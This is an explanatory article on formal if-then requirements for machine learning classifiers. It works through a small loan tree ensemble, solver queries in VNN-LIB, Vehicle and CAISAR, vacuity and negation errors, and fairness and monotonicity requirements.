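# If-then requirements for machine learning models: how they are written and checked

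## What an if-then requirement on a trained model says

An if-then requirement on a machine learning model is a statement that if the input meets one condition, the output meets another. A bank might require that its credit model approve every applicant who has a high income and has never defaulted on a loan. An aircraft maker might require that a collision-avoidance model never report a clear path while another aircraft approaches head-on. Such a requirement applies to every input the model can receive, including inputs that appear in no data set. Computer scientists have written these requirements for ordinary programs since the 1960s and for neural networks since the 2010s.

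The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as "approve" and "decline". Training sets a classifier's internal numbers from examples. Those numbers stay fixed once training ends, so the trained classifier is a mathematical function f. It takes a list of feature values x, such as a person's income and repayment record, computes a score, and compares the score with a threshold to reach a decision. The same x always produces the same decision. If a lender retrains the model, the result is a different function, and anything established about the old one has to be checked again. The input space of f is the set of all combinations of feature values it accepts, whether or not any real person has them.

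### A small loan model

The running example is a loan model small enough to work through by hand. Its three features are income (0 to 200, in thousands), number of past defaults (0 to 5), and group (0 or 1). Group stands for a protected attribute, meaning a feature such as sex or race whose use in decisions is limited by law or policy. The model is a tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several decision trees. Each tree is a short series of questions that ends in a number.

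| Tree | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | income at least 60 | +2 |
| Tree 1 | income below 60 | −1 |
| Tree 2 | one or more defaults | −2 |
| Tree 2 | no defaults, group 1 | +2 |
| Tree 2 | no defaults, group 0 | +0.5 |

The model approves an applicant if the sum is above 0 and declines otherwise. For an applicant in group 0 with an income of 80 and one past default, tree 1 gives +2 and tree 2 gives −2. The sum is 0, so the model declines.

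### Condition, consequence and counterexample

A requirement has the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", or in symbols ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). P is the condition, which restricts the inputs, and Q is the consequence, which restricts the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the same formula as the problem that current checking tools for neural networks solve. The first requirement on the loan model, requirement A, is:

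**A.** For every applicant x, if x has an income of at least 60 and no defaults, then the model approves x.

The word "implies" has a narrower meaning in logic than in conversation. It claims no causal link between P and Q. It is shorthand for "not P, or Q", so its truth depends only on whether each part is true:

| P(x): income at least 60 and no defaults | Q(f(x)): the model approves | P(x) implies Q(f(x)) |
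|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The applicant with an income of 80 and one default belongs in the last row. This applicant does not meet A's condition, so A allows any decision, including declining. Only the second row breaks the requirement. An input in that row is a counterexample because it meets the condition but its output does not satisfy the consequence.

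*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives a small example. The function adds 1 to its input, the condition is x ≤ 0.1, and the consequence is that the result is at most 1. The requirement is false because setting x to 0.1 gives 1.1. Yet every x at or below 0 passes, so someone who tried only negative numbers would never find the fault. A single counterexample refutes a requirement, and anybody can check it by running the model, but proving a requirement takes an argument that covers the whole input space. The loan model has 2,412 possible inputs if incomes come in whole thousands, and infinitely many if income can be any number in its range.

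Some requirements compare two runs of the model. The second requirement on the loan model, B, is one of these pair requirements:

**B.** For any two applicants x and x′, if they have the same income and number of defaults and differ only in group, then the model makes the same decision for both.

A counterexample to B is a pair of applicants. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give the general version for loans: two people who agree on all non-sensitive features must receive the same classification. Whether this is the right notion of fairness is a separate question, which belongs with the definitions of fairness for such classifiers. Tree 2 gives the two groups different points, but that alone does not make B false, because B concerns decisions and two different sums can lie on the same side of 0. Neither A nor B has been settled yet.

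### Requirements that hold for an empty reason

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, as two rows of the truth table show. If no input meets the condition, the requirement therefore holds whatever the model does. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Incomes in the loan model stop at 200, so "the model approves every applicant with an income of at least 250" is true, and so is "the model declines every applicant with an income of at least 250". If a bank recorded incomes in thousands of dollars but wrote its condition in single dollars, nearly any requirement would hold vacuously.

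Chip designers met this problem early. A standard requirement on a circuit is that a grant eventually follows every request, and *LASA* (2025) points out that a system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, who reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. The 20% figure is for circuits, where conditions can depend on long sequences of events, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate for a credit model with a few dozen named columns. The remedy still applies to if-then requirements on such a model, where it is enough to check separately whether any input meets P. According to *Bounded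 Loops* (2026), commercial tools for checking hardware now run a vacuity check as a standard last step, but the hand-written tests around AI agents mostly lack an equivalent.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A requirement on a yes-or-no classifier can state either a sufficient or a necessary condition for a yes. A sufficient condition has the form "if P, then yes", which means that meeting P is enough to get a yes. Requirement A is of this kind. A necessary condition has the form "if yes, then P", which means that nobody gets a yes without meeting P. This is logically equivalent to "if not P, then no", which restricts the input first and the output second, as a sufficient condition does.

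In the loan model, having no defaults is necessary for approval, and a few lines of arithmetic can prove it. Anyone with a default receives −2 from tree 2 and at most +2 from tree 1, so the sum is never above 0 and the model declines the applicant. This holds for all incomes, both groups and any number of defaults from one to five.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, illustrate sufficient and necessary conditions with a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, are sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair with one arm hidden is also a pedestrian. Being under eight feet tall is necessary but not sufficient. Checking the first condition on an array of pixels requires a definition of "leg", which is as hard to write as a definition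 of "pedestrian". Models that decide about people from tables of data largely avoid this problem. Income and past defaults are inputs, so a condition on them can be checked directly, although the recorded value may still be wrong about the person.

The sufficient and necessary conditions would determine every decision if they were the same, but in the loan example they differ. Under requirement A, the model must approve people with no defaults and an income of at least 60. Under the necessary condition, it must reject anyone with a default. Neither condition covers a person with no defaults and an income of 45, so the model can approve or reject that person, subject only to requirements such as B that compare applicants with each other.

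### Why accuracy is no substitute, and why requirements stay partial

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training on which the model's answer matches the recorded one. Because accuracy is an average over the whole test set, it can hide errors on a small group. If 20 of 10,000 past applicants in the test set meet some condition, a model that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Conversely, a model that approved everybody would satisfy A and B but ruin the lender. Requirements and accuracy measure different things, so a bank needs to check both.

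Accuracy is an even weaker guide to whether a model meets a pair requirement, because it compares each applicant's decision with that applicant's own outcome, and the data may contain no two people who differ only in group. Cordeiro and colleagues make a related point about robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. They argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone because the requirement covers inputs outside the data set.

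Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it leaves some outputs open. Most learned models have no complete specification, so they can't be checked against a correct answer for every input. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how one could specify a module that tells humans from other objects. Bollig writes that anyone who could define the difference between pictures of dogs and cats would probably not need the network. Similarly, a bank trains a lending model because nobody can list in advance the people who will repay.

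The training set cannot replace the missing specification either. Salay and Czarnecki argue that it is always incomplete, is not guaranteed to be representative, and tends to contain few examples of rare but dangerous cases. A partial specification covers only part of the model's behaviour, but it can apply to infinitely many inputs.

Somebody still has to choose which partial requirements to write, and some researchers consider that harder than checking them. To avoid this problem, Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers specify the whole system instead of the learned component, for example by requiring that a vehicle always keep a minimum distance from other objects. This works well where the system's goal is physical and measurable. It helps less with a loan model whose decision is nearly the system's whole output, because the requirements on the system and the model are then almost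 the same.

### From programs to aircraft

The if-then form comes from the study of ordinary programs. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which built on earlier work by Floyd, introduced the notation P{Q}R, where Q is the program, P is a precondition that is true before it starts, and R describes the result when it ends. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It has no precondition, and Hoare proved in twelve lines its postcondition that x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, with the remainder smaller than y.

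The notation describes the result only if the program finishes. When y is 0, the subtraction never ends, and the statement still counts as true, much as a vacuous requirement does. Tree ensembles and ordinary feed-forward networks always finish after a fixed number of steps, so they don't need this condition. Hoare's complaint about the programming practice of his day remains more relevant. Programmers tried a reasonably wide variety of cases and, when those worked, believed that the program always would.

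Nearly fifty years later, the same complaint applied to neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had built the system around a table of more than 2 gigabytes that mapped sensor readings to advice, and they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together took less than 3 megabytes. Each network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations could rule out faults between the tested points of a continuous function. They instead wrote requirements and gave them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that there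 are none.

Property 3 became one of the best known of these requirements. In words, if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The exact condition is:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
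- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more

The then-part requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues found that the property held on all 42 networks they checked. They left out three networks for cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another minute. The result covers every real-valued input in the region, which simulation cannot do. But the region is small. At those speeds the two aircraft close the gap in under a second, and Property 3 does not constrain the advice when the intruder is 1,900 feet away.

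A counterexample does not always mean the model is faulty. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers reported that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, even when that advisory was to turn.

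The reliability of a "holds" verdict depends on the checker. A checker is sound if it never gives that verdict for a false requirement, and complete if it always gives it for a true one. Suppose someone runs 10,000 random applicants through the loan model and reports "holds" if none of them breaks the requirement. This check is complete, because a true requirement always passes, but unsound, because it can miss a rare counterexample. A checker that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Katz and colleagues proved that their mathematical procedure is both sound and complete, but their program used rounded numbers, and they described true soundness under such arithmetic as a goal for future work. Completeness also doesn't limit how long a check takes. Their solver timed out without a verdict on Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large.

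## Writing a requirement as a query

A requirement covers every applicant, while a solver searches for values that satisfy a formula. So somebody has to rewrite the requirement as a question about one unknown applicant before a solver can check it.

### From every applicant to some applicant

A requirement is true exactly when it has no counterexample, that is, when no x satisfies both P(x) and not Q(f(x)). As Cordeiro and colleagues describe them, the checking tools for neural networks look for such an x or conclude that there is none. For requirement A on the loan model, the translation takes five steps:

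1. Fix the range of each feature: income from 0 to 200, defaults a whole number from 0 to 5, group 0 or 1.
2. Write P as conditions on the input: income ≥ 60 and defaults = 0.
3. Write Q as an inequality on the output: sum > 0.
4. Negate Q and leave P as it is. The opposite of "sum > 0" is "sum ≤ 0".
5. Ask whether any applicant satisfies the ranges, P and the negated Q together.

If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no applicant violates the requirement, so it holds. If the solver answers "satisfiable", the requirement is false, and the solver returns the values it found as a counterexample. The two answers are easy to mix up because "satisfiable" sounds like a pass.

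A deliberately bad requirement shows how this works:

**C.** For every applicant x, if x has an income of at least 60, then the model approves x.

The query for C is "income ≥ 60 and sum ≤ 0". The applicant with an income of 80 and one default, whose sum is exactly 0, satisfies it, so C is false.

The formula also has to contain the model. Otherwise nothing would tie the sum to the applicant's features. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, show how to do this for tree ensembles. Each tree becomes a choice between its branches, with a variable W for the number at the end of the branch, and a further variable F equals the total. The loan model then looks like this:

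```
    [ (income ≥ 60 and W1 = 2) or (income < 60 and W1 = −1) ]
and [ (defaults ≥ 1 and W2 = −2)
      or (defaults < 1 and group = 1 and W2 = 2)
      or (defaults < 1 and group = 0 and W2 = 0.5) ]
and F = W1 + W2
```

For each applicant, this formula is true only when F equals the sum the model computes. Adding "and income ≥ 60 and defaults = 0 and F ≤ 0" gives the complete query for A. Devos and colleagues pass such formulas to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not" together with arithmetic.

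### The same query in VNN-LIB

For neural networks, the query and the model usually sit in separate files. The network is in ONNX, a standard file format for trained models, and the query is in a language called VNN-LIB, which many solvers read and which the field's annual competition uses. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that the separation is deliberate, because it lets a solver check the file that will actually run and not a copy rewritten as a formula. The loan model is not a neural network, but its requirements can still illustrate the language if one imagines it stored in an ONNX file. Without the version line that opens a real file, requirement A becomes:

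```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input  X real [3])     ; income, defaults, group
  (declare-output Y real [1]))    ; the sum

; ranges
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 200.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 5.0)))
(assert (or  (== X[2] 0.0) (== X[2] 1.0)))

; P: income at least 60, no defaults
(assert (>= X[0] 60.0))
(assert (== X[1] 0.0))

; not Q: the model declines
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
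```

The operator comes first in each bracket, so the last line means Y[0] ≤ 0. Counting starts at zero, so X[0] is the income. All the "assert" lines have to be true together. The language has "and", "or", arithmetic and comparisons, but no "not", "implies" or "for every", so whoever writes the query has to do the negation by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of version 1.0, and it is still true of version 2.0.

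Version 1.0 had larger gaps. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output, so nobody could write requirement B in it directly. Researchers worked around this by merging two copies of a network into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a solver then can't reuse results from one copy when analysing the other, and that the merged file is not the one deployed. Version 1.0 also had no way to state which kind of numbers a solver should use in its calculations.

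It also had no official grammar, and developers of different solvers implemented incompatible variants. Descriptions of it disagree about whether it allows "or". Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that VNN-LIB restricts a specification to constraints joined by "and", while Roy and colleagues count "or" among the connectives that both versions share.

In version 2.0, published in May 2026, requirement B takes two declarations. The words "equal-to" state that both refer to the same model file:

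```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input  X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network loan_copy
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input  V real [3])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

; ranges for X and V as in the query for A

(assert (== X[0] V[0]))    ; same income
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))    ; same defaults
(assert (!= X[2] V[2]))    ; different group
(assert (>  Y[0] 0.0))     ; the model approves X
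(assert (<= W[0] 0.0))     ; and declines V
```

The consequence of B is "the same decision for both", so its negation is "approve one and decline the other". The query needs only one of the two ways this could happen, because the solver can put either group in either copy. The line about different groups is optional here, because if the groups were equal as well, X and V would be the same applicant and could not receive two decisions.

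A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", applies to two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. A lender could use it to check that the new version approves everyone the old version approved. Version 2.0 also lets a query restrict hidden values, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

Every input and output now has a number type. Types such as float32 and int32 stand for the rounded or whole numbers that computers store, and a solver has to respect them. The type "real", which both queries above use, lets the solver calculate as if numbers were exact, which can lead to a wrong verdict when rounding matters. Many existing solvers already made that assumption implicitly. Roy and colleagues chose to keep such solvers within the standard, as long as the query's author explicitly accepts the assumption.

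The last addition is a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Without this definition, nobody could prove that a program that writes or simplifies queries preserves their meaning. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language whose compiler checks proofs. ONNX has no formal semantics, so the standard lists what a model format must supply, including the function that each model file computes, and defines a query's meaning in terms of those items. How exact a query is therefore still depends on how exactly they are defined for ONNX.

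### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB files grow with the number of inputs. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness requirement on a network for small images takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Two higher-level languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, let people write the requirement in roughly its mathematical form, and a program expands and negates it.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe Vehicle. Requirement A in its notation is:

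```
type Applicant = Tensor Real [3]
income = 0; defaults = 1; group = 2

@network loan : Applicant -> Tensor Real [1]

valid : Applicant -> Bool
valid x = 0 <= x ! income <= 200 and 0 <= x ! defaults <= 5
          and 0 <= x ! group <= 1

qualifies : Applicant -> Bool
qualifies x = 60 <= x ! income and x ! defaults <= 0

@property
requirementA = forall x . valid x and qualifies x => 0 < loan x ! 0
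```

The expression "x ! income" picks the income out of the list x. The last line is the requirement, written with "for all" and an arrow, and a reader who has never seen a solver can compare it with the English sentence.

CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for proving ordinary programs correct. There, the same requirement is:

```
goal requirement_A:
  let loan = Model.read_model "loan.onnx" in
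  forall x. Vector.has_length x 3 ->
    valid x ->
    (60.0:t) .<= x[0] -> x[1] .<= (0.0:t) ->
    let y = loan @@ x in
    (0.0:t) .< y[0]
```

Each arrow adds a condition, and "loan @@ x" applies the model to x. "valid" stands for the feature ranges, which the author defines separately. A pair requirement applies the model twice, to x and to a second vector.

The two snippets look much alike, but they are used differently. The Vehicle compiler turns one specification into a penalty term for training the network, queries for the solver Marabou, and a statement that can be used in a larger proof. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this on a car that steers against a crosswind. The requirement on the network is that if the last two sensor readings are within 3.25 units of the centre, then the steering output lies within a certain band. A separate proof about the car and the wind uses this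 requirement to show that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Vehicle also keeps a fingerprint of the network file it checked, so nobody can unknowingly apply the larger proof to a network that has since been retrained.

CAISAR supports more solvers than Vehicle, and Alberti and colleagues connect it to nine verification tools. It also accepts support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and boosted tree ensembles from the XGBoost library. This makes it a better fit for credit models, many of which are tree ensembles. Vehicle includes the length of each input list in the list's type, so its compiler catches a length mismatch before any solver starts. Cordeiro and colleagues name the lack of such types as a limitation of CAISAR.

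CAISAR can express more than its solvers accept because it moves parts of the requirement into the network. If a requirement applies two networks and adds their outputs, CAISAR builds one larger network that computes the sum and writes an ordinary query about it. The same technique handles unit conversion. Most networks work on rescaled inputs and outputs, so the numbers in a requirement have to be converted to the network's scale. For example, one requirement for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow, which is about 3.99 on the network's scale. People usually convert such numbers by hand. With CAISAR, they can write 1,500 and put the conversion formula in the specification.

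When Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten ACAS Xu requirements, the converted versions added enough work that the solver PyRAT ran out of time on many of them. A Python version of the solver Marabou reported counterexamples for three requirements that should have none. The researchers traced these errors to a mismatch between the Python version and the original solver, and reported it to the developers. They also wrote a requirement that two networks give nearly equal outputs over their whole input range, and every solver they tried timed out on it.

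### Queries about partly described people

Another family of languages uses descriptions of people with some features left blank. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called FOIL, for models whose features and decisions are all yes or no. Its example is a bank that records seven facts about each applicant, including whether the person is married and has children. A description gives each feature the value 1, 0 or ⊥, where ⊥ means "not specified". A married applicant without children is written as (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥).

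FOIL has only two basic statements. Pos(x) means that x has no blanks and the model approves it. The statement x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is filled in, so that y adds detail to x or equals it. Everything else comes from combining these two with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For instance, a description has no blanks if nothing can add to it:

Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y ⇒ y ⊆ x)

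And everyone who fits description x is approved if:

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y and Full(y)) ⇒ Pos(y))

The predicate AllPos expresses an if-then requirement: if an applicant fits the description, the model approves them. To write requirements for the loan model this way, we turn its features into three yes-or-no questions: is income at least 60, are there any defaults, and is the applicant in group 1? Requirement A is then AllPos(1, 0, ⊥). Another predicate, AllNeg, means that the model declines everyone who fits the description. The proof that the model declines anyone with a default is therefore a proof of AllNeg(⊥, 1, ⊥).

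Requirement B holds exactly when the loan model is not biased as Arenas and colleagues define it. They call a decision biased if another person with the same unprotected features gets the opposite decision, and a model biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They add that this definition misses many other kinds of unfairness and offer it only as an example.

Turning a numeric feature into yes-or-no questions means dividing its values into bands, which depend on the requirement as well as on the model. A decision tree that splits age at 16 and 24 treats a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old alike, so three age bands are enough to describe its behaviour. If a query also splits age at 18, the translation needs four: up to 16, 17 to 18, 19 to 24, and over 24. Conditions that combine features, such as "income is at least three times the monthly repayment", can't be expressed this way, but VNN-LIB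 can state them directly.

In July 2026, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues revised FOIL in *EXPLAINER* because it was too weak and took too much computation to evaluate. They wanted to explain single decisions, and they define an explanation as a set of facts about an applicant such that everyone who shares those facts gets the same decision. Each explanation is thus an if-then requirement that holds and whose condition the applicant meets. People usually want the explanation with the fewest facts, but the researchers proved that no FOIL formula can pick it out, even for decision trees.

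The difficulty is one of counting. Imagine a model with five yes-or-no features that approves anyone with the first two or with the last three. An applicant with all five has two explanations, and neither can lose a fact and still suffice. FOIL can express that much, but it cannot express in general that two facts are fewer than three. The new language, ExplAIner, adds a relation that compares how many features two descriptions fill in. It has three layers:

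- Formulas in the atomic layer concern only the descriptions themselves, such as whether one adds detail to another.
- The quantified layer brings in the model through AllPos and AllNeg. It allows "there is a description such that", but "for every" only over descriptions with a single filled-in feature.
- The top layer combines such formulas with "and", "or" and "not".

Negating an outermost "there is" gives an unrestricted "for every". The layers rule out long chains of "for every … there is … for every", which make FOIL queries take so much computation to evaluate. If-then requirements don't need such chains, so they can still be written under this restriction.

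### Background knowledge and people who cannot exist

The formulas so far allow any combination of values within the ranges. With the type "real", the query for B allows an applicant with 2.5 defaults. Larger models have many more impossible combinations, and the common objection to solver results is that they concern people who cannot exist.

Devos and colleagues deal with this by adding background knowledge to the query, as a condition K(x) that says which inputs are possible. The query becomes "K(x) and P(x) and not Q(f(x))". Some background knowledge is about the subject matter, such as the rule in their football example that a cross has to end in the opponent's penalty area. The rest is about how the data was prepared. The most common case is one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature that has several categories with one 0-or-1 column per category. Employment status might become three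 columns for "employed", "self-employed" and "unemployed". In real data exactly one of them is 1, but the model also accepts inputs in which all three are 1 or all three are 0.

If the loan model had these columns in positions 3 to 5 and years in the current job in position 6, the background knowledge in VNN-LIB would be:

```
(assert (or (== X[3] 0.0) (== X[3] 1.0)))   ; the same for X[4], X[5]
(assert (== (+ X[3] X[4] X[5]) 1.0))        ; exactly one status
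(assert (or (== X[5] 0.0) (== X[6] 0.0)))   ; if unemployed, no years in job
```

The last line links two features through the implication "if unemployed, then zero years in the current job", written as "not unemployed, or zero years" because the language has no "implies". The query includes background knowledge unchanged and negates only Q.

Omitting the constraints that rule out impossible inputs can badly distort the results. Devos and colleagues point out that a solver can reach very large outputs by combining branches of different trees that no possible person would reach together. They suggest working in rounds, checking the answer each time, adding the constraint it violates, and running the query again.

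An "unsatisfiable" verdict is reliable even without background constraints, because a requirement that holds for all combinations of values also holds for the possible ones. A counterexample is less reliable, since it may describe an impossible combination. Constraints that are too strict make "unsatisfiable" verdicts unreliable, because they exclude cases that can occur. Suppose a lender adds the rule that nobody under 21 owns a house. This is nearly always true, but the proof no longer covers a 20-year-old who has inherited one. It is therefore safe to add facts that follow from the encoding, but not facts that are merely typical of people.

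For most models, nobody can write K exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues think a network should only have to meet requirements on inputs it will really encounter, but they concede that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is to allow only inputs close to a training example. This may be the best available option for images, but for a credit model it would limit the check to people who resemble past applicants, although requirements are most useful for people whom the data cover badly. Cordeiro and colleagues' view also leaves out faulty records. If a clerk ticks both "employed" and "unemployed", the record describes no possible person, but the model still makes a decision on it. A lender could reasonably run the query both with and without background knowledge, and treat a counterexample that appears only without it as a reason to reject such records before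 they reach the model.

### Errors in writing the query

Some mistakes make a query too easy to satisfy. If the writer forgets to negate Q in requirement A, the solver returns an applicant with a high income and no defaults whom the model approves. If the writer negates "if P then Q" as "if P then not Q", any applicant with an income of 30 satisfies the query, because an implication with a false condition is true. Both mistakes are easy to catch, because running the model on the supposed counterexample shows that it doesn't violate the requirement.

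Mistakes that make a query too hard to satisfy are more dangerous, because "unsatisfiable" comes with no example to inspect. For example, the requirement that the loan model's sum always lies between −2 and 3 is false, since the sum can be as low as −3 and as high as 4. The correct negation is "below −2 or above 3". If someone writes "below −2 and above 3" instead, the verdict will be "unsatisfiable" for every model, because no number meets both conditions.

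Confusing "<" with "≤" can have the same effect. The negation of "sum > 0" includes the case where the sum is exactly 0. That case may be too rare to matter in a model with finely graded outputs, and Alberti and colleagues call its probability negligible for support vector machines. It can matter in tree ensembles whose branches end in round numbers. In the loan model, the sum is exactly 0 for every applicant with an income of at least 60 and at least one default. These applicants account for 1,410 of the 2,412 possible inputs when incomes are whole thousands. If the query for requirement C uses "sum < 0" instead of "sum ≤ 0", it is unsatisfiable, and C appears to hold even though the model declines all 1,410 of them.

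A requirement also passes without warning when no allowed input meets its condition. If the writer of requirement A enters the income in single dollars, as X[0] ≥ 60000, the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds vacuously. The writer can detect this by deleting the line for "not Q" and rerunning the query with only the ranges, the background knowledge and P. If this second query is also unsatisfiable, no allowed input meets P, and the first verdict doesn't depend on the model. This check is only necessary after a "holds" verdict, since a counterexample already shows that some input meets P.

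Background knowledge can make a condition impossible to satisfy. Suppose a data set stores sex in two one-hot columns, and a pair requirement covers two applicants who differ only in the "female" column. The background knowledge says that each applicant has exactly one of the two columns equal to 1. Changing a single column breaks that rule, so no such pair exists, and any model would pass this test for sex discrimination. The second query reveals this problem, and letting both columns change together fixes it.

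A "satisfiable" answer to the second query is also useful because it includes a sample applicant who meets the condition. If the sample has an impossible value, such as 2.5 defaults, the query needs more background knowledge. But one sample does not show that the condition covers the people its author intended. For example, if a misplaced decimal point changes the minimum income from 20 to 200, applicants at the top of the income range still meet the condition, so it passes the check.

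## Requirements for classifiers that decide about people

Requirement A guarantees a decision to everyone who meets a condition, and requirement B prevents one feature from affecting the decision. Regulators and researchers have proposed several other kinds of requirement for models that grant loans, shortlist job applicants or award benefits. In the formulas below, f(x) is the decision on person x, and s(x) is the score that the model compares with its threshold.

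### Guaranteed approval or refusal

Guarantees like requirement A have the form:

∀x: P(x) ⇒ f(x) = approve

A requirement can also guarantee a refusal, with "decline" in place of "approve". A hospital might require its hiring model to reject every applicant for a surgeon's post who has no medical licence. A welfare agency might require its model to approve every claim from a household with a child and an income below the legal limit. Conditions like these often come directly from a written policy.

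### Monotonicity

A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else unchanged, never moves the score in the wrong direction. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) gives a general definition for credit scoring. For income it becomes:

∀x, x′: (income(x) ≤ income(x′), and x and x′ agree on everything else) ⇒ s(x) ≤ s(x′)

The loan model satisfies this because tree 1 gives more points for incomes of 60 or more and tree 2 does not use income. The model is also monotonic in defaults, with the inequality reversed.

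Monotonicity helps a lender justify its decisions. In an example from *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020), the lender can explain that an applicant gets a larger loan because her income is higher. A stronger version in the same paper requires a higher income to bring a larger loan even if other features change too. That version would rank everybody by income alone, so few lenders would want it.

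A model trained on real data can violate monotonicity. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) describes a model trained on records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, only 122 of whom were three or more months behind on payments. The model fit the noise in those few records and predicted fewer defaults for people five to six months behind than for people two to three months behind. In one set of experiments, forcing the model to be monotonic barely changed its accuracy.

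A related requirement compares the effects of two features. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) gives the example that one more debt over two months late should raise the predicted risk at least as much as one more debt one to two months late. If r(m, n) is the predicted risk for a person with m debts of the first kind and n of the second, then r(m + 1, n) ≥ r(m, n + 1). Sometimes such a requirement is reasonable only when both features start at the same level. For example, a university may value mathematics above verbal skills, but a student with strong mathematics and very weak verbal scores may gain more by improving the verbal score.

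A monotonic model can still be unfair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that monotonicity constrains the direction of features' effects, not the error rates in different groups. The loan model is monotonic in income and defaults for both groups, even though tree 2 gives group 1 more points.

### No effect of a protected attribute

In symbols, Bollig's general version of requirement B uses a set K of features that are allowed to matter:

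∀x, x′: (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every feature i in K) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

In hiring, K might contain qualifications and experience but not sex or age. Everything outside K can differ at the same time, so the requirement also applies to a comparison between a young woman and an older man.

The requirement covers all inputs, so checking it can reveal differences that comparing a few people would miss. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) describes a lender who judges men mainly by credit score and women mainly by employment history. A man and a woman with similar applications may both get a loan for different reasons, and approval rates may also be equal. But if the difference in reasoning ever affects a decision, then for at least one record the model's decision depends on the applicant's sex. If no such record exists, the model applies the same decision rule to both sexes, even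 if their scores differ.

### Similar treatment of similar people

Requirement B compares only people who match exactly on everything else, so a difference of one dollar in income takes a pair outside it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a broader principle, that a classifier should treat any two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Their classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a fixed decision. The requirement is:

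∀x, y: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different two people are, and D measures how different their probabilities are. With only two outcomes, D can be the difference between the two approval probabilities. Suppose d is the difference in income divided by 40,000 and capped at 1. A bank could then approve nobody with an income of 40,000 and everybody with an income of 80,000, with the probability rising evenly in between. Applicants with incomes of 59,000 and 60,000 would have approval probabilities of 47.5% and 50%, and this difference of 2.5 percentage points is the largest that d allows for them.

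The drawback is that the classifier draws its decisions at random. Lecture slides from Duke University note that the guarantee covers only the probabilities, and that an individual may still get an unlucky draw. Two identical applicants could get different decisions from the bank. An ordinary classifier involves no random draw, but its probabilities are all 0 or 1, so it could give two people different decisions only if the distance between them were at least 1.

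Another option is to apply the principle to the score. Lecture notes from the University of Washington use an if-then form with one tolerance for inputs and one for outputs:

∀x, y: d(x, y) ≤ ε ⇒ |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ ε′

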